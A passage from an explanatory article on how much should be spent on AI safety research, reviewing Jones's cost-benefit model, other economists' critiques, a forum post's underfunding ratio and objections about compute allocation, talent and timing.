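| The danger comes in 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| People also value a future population the size of today's | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random values, including risks from 0 to 2 per cent and lives worth $5 million to $15 million. The optimal level of safety spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. The zeros come from runs where the risk is tiny or money barely reduces it. Their share depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it doesn't mean there is a one in three chance that safety spending is pointless. When he let the risk go up to 10 per cent, the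 zeros fell to 13 per cent of runs and the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP.

The size of these results is hard to reconcile with Jones's own starting point. At $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years costs each American about $134,000. In return, the risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model probably counts ten years of the spending's effects but only one year of the consumption people give up. If so, the recommended amounts are far too high, and the 1.8 per cent would hold for a single year's spending but not for the same share every year for a decade. Under the baseline assumptions, even the first dollar would then buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

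The 40 cents depends on a guess about effectiveness, so it doesn't show that safety spending is poor value. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so an extra $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 3 in 10 million. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of about 1 in 10 million. Someone who thinks a few hundred good researchers could find a way to control advanced AI would expect far more than 3 in 10 million, while anyone who considers the problem hopeless would expect no reduction. Nobody has measured the actual reduction, and the calculation doesn't include what companies spend on capability.

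Jones is less sure of the exact amount than his averages suggest. In slides from August 2025, he concluded that spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about his work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we’re spending now".

### What other economists make of it

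Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They calculate that even at the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid the danger. They call the present underinvestment "colossal". But they compare a world that faces the risk with one that has paid to be certain of a good outcome. The 10 per cent is therefore the most that certainty would be worth, and certainty is not available.

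The case for spending more on prevention doesn't depend on AI or on concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes such as nuclear wars and pandemics.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly, but doubts that governments value preventing extinction as highly as he does. She estimates that the United States has spent, at a generous count, $3 billion on asteroid defense, and that this cut the ten-year risk to the population by about 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million value of a life in Jones's model. If lives were valued at the lower figure, optimal spending in Jones's baseline would be zero.

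Governments don't necessarily spend the right amount, though. Chevalier suggests that voters may struggle to judge very small risks, and that countries can leave the spending to others because preventing extinction protects everyone. If so, the asteroid budget is also too small, and AI safety is probably underfunded for the same reasons.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari puts US spending on limiting climate change at about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP and AI investment at about 1 per cent. If safety spending were 8 per cent of GDP, Jones's average, the capability-to-safety ratio would be 1 to 8, which nobody who quotes 2,000 to 1 is asking for. Lashkari also questions whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both.

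### Underfunded by a factor of a thousand

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a post on an effective altruism forum, uses Jones's results to calculate the ratio of recommended to actual spending. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so three OOMs are a factor of a thousand. The post puts recommended American spending at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year and actual worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, a ratio of roughly 3,000 to 15,000.

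This looks like Tristan Harris's 2,000 to 1, but the number on top is recommended safety spending instead of capability spending:

underfunding ratio = recommended safety spending / actual safety spending

| Change | Capability-to-safety ratio | Underfunding ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Capability spending doubles | Doubles | Stays the same |
| Safety spending doubles | Halves | Halves |
| Economists halve the recommended amount | Stays the same | Halves |

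The underfunding ratio includes the premise that Hinton's argument lacks, because its numerator is an estimate of the right amount to spend. The ratio is therefore only as accurate as that estimate. The post's upper figure also doesn't match its source. If 1 per cent of GDP is $290 billion, 8 per cent is about $2.3 trillion, not $1.5 trillion.

The denominator is already out of date. Based on the grant totals in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, $290 billion is about 530 times actual spending for 2025 and about 160 times the forecast for 2026. Jones's lower figure of $100 billion is about 55 times the 2026 forecast. These shortfalls are still large, but all are less than a thousandfold.

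A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk reduction per dollar the post's summary assumed. The commenter worried that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, noting that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. Another commenter noted that some charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's model. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who already use values like $10 million in cost-benefit analyses. The two amounts also measure different things, since the $10 million is what Americans would pay to avoid a death among themselves and the $5,000 is what it costs to prevent one somewhere else.

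### Objections to inferring underspending from a ratio

Companies can object that safety is part of ordinary AI work, so no separate budget covers it. Semafor quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "more and more of the company thinks about those issues all the time". If he is right, the usual safety figures are too low and the ratios too high. Outsiders can't tell by how much until more companies publish the kind of information Anthropic disclosed for one week in July 2026.

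But ordinary work will fix only some safety problems. A company has a strong reason to fix a chatbot that annoys its customers, but much less reason to study a failure that hasn't happened yet. Bengio and colleagues note that some kinds of robustness improve as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse. Larger models are also harder to understand, and more capable ones are better at producing false but convincing answers. The objection is therefore strong if safety includes everything that makes a product reliable, but weak if it means keeping control of systems more capable than today's.

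A ratio based on data-centre spending mostly counts buildings and chips, not research. But the same chips can serve different purposes. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool", which it can direct to research or to customers. A company that wants to do more safety research can assign more chips to it.

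Gan's model divides a company's computing into 50 per cent for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers, which is a capability-to-safety ratio of 10 to 1. Raising safety to 15 per cent by taking computing from customers would lower the ratio to 3.3 to 1 without slowing capability research. Taking it from capability research instead would lower the ratio to 2.7 to 1 but delay that research. A target ratio alone does not specify which source to use, and which one involves the smaller loss depends mostly on how much customers would gain when the company finishes its research and can give them the freed chips.

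Safety research may also be cheap, or short of people rather than money. If the field needed 1,000 full-time researchers at $600,000 each, they would cost $600 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of the $581.7 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2025. The ratio would then be nearly 1,000 to 1, and the field would look badly neglected even though it had all the staff it needed. Bengio and colleagues partly support this objection when they write that some safety problems may need breakthroughs, which more money can't guarantee.

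Evidence from inside the companies suggests that the field could use more money. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained about a shortage of chips, and the experiments Hinton wants on systems almost as intelligent as people would need a great many. Money can also relieve a shortage of people by paying for doctoral places and salaries, though this takes years. The objection gives good reason to doubt that the field could use $100 billion next year, but little reason to doubt that it could use twice what it has.

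Some people reject the idea that more safety research would help. Semafor cites Tamlyn Hunt, who argued in Scientific American that nobody can hope to control a superintelligent system and that the only safe course is to pause AI development. Hunt would presumably consider it a waste to spend a third of research budgets on safety. A pause would also lower the ratio, by cutting capability spending, so two people who both find 2,000 to 1 alarming can disagree about whether to fund more safety research or pause development.

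The hardest objection to answer is that totals matter more than shares. A discovery about how to make AI honest is equally valuable whether the industry spends $10 billion or $1 trillion on data centres. By the available counts, which used different methods, safety spending nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, but relative to corporate investment it rose only from 0.07 to 0.09 per cent. In Gan's model, computing doubles every six months, so a company that keeps safety's share at 5 per cent uses eight times as much computing for it after eighteen months.

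Whether that is enough depends on whether the problem grows too. Researchers need to find a general method only once, so for that work the total matters most. But companies have to repeat testing for every new model, and the amount of monitoring needed grows with the number of people and AI agents using the system, so a fixed total would fall behind. Gan assumes, but did not measure, that safety knowledge grows with the share of computing rather than the amount, so in his model the eightfold increase produces no faster progress.

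The timing of safety research also matters. Gan finds that a company should usually do more of it early, relative to the computing it gives customers, because knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. In one scenario, doing more safety work early and giving customers less computing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Gan stresses that such numbers depend on the judgements about risk he put into the model. But if he is right about timing, two companies with the same average safety share over three years could face quite different risks, and a ratio for the whole period would not distinguish them.
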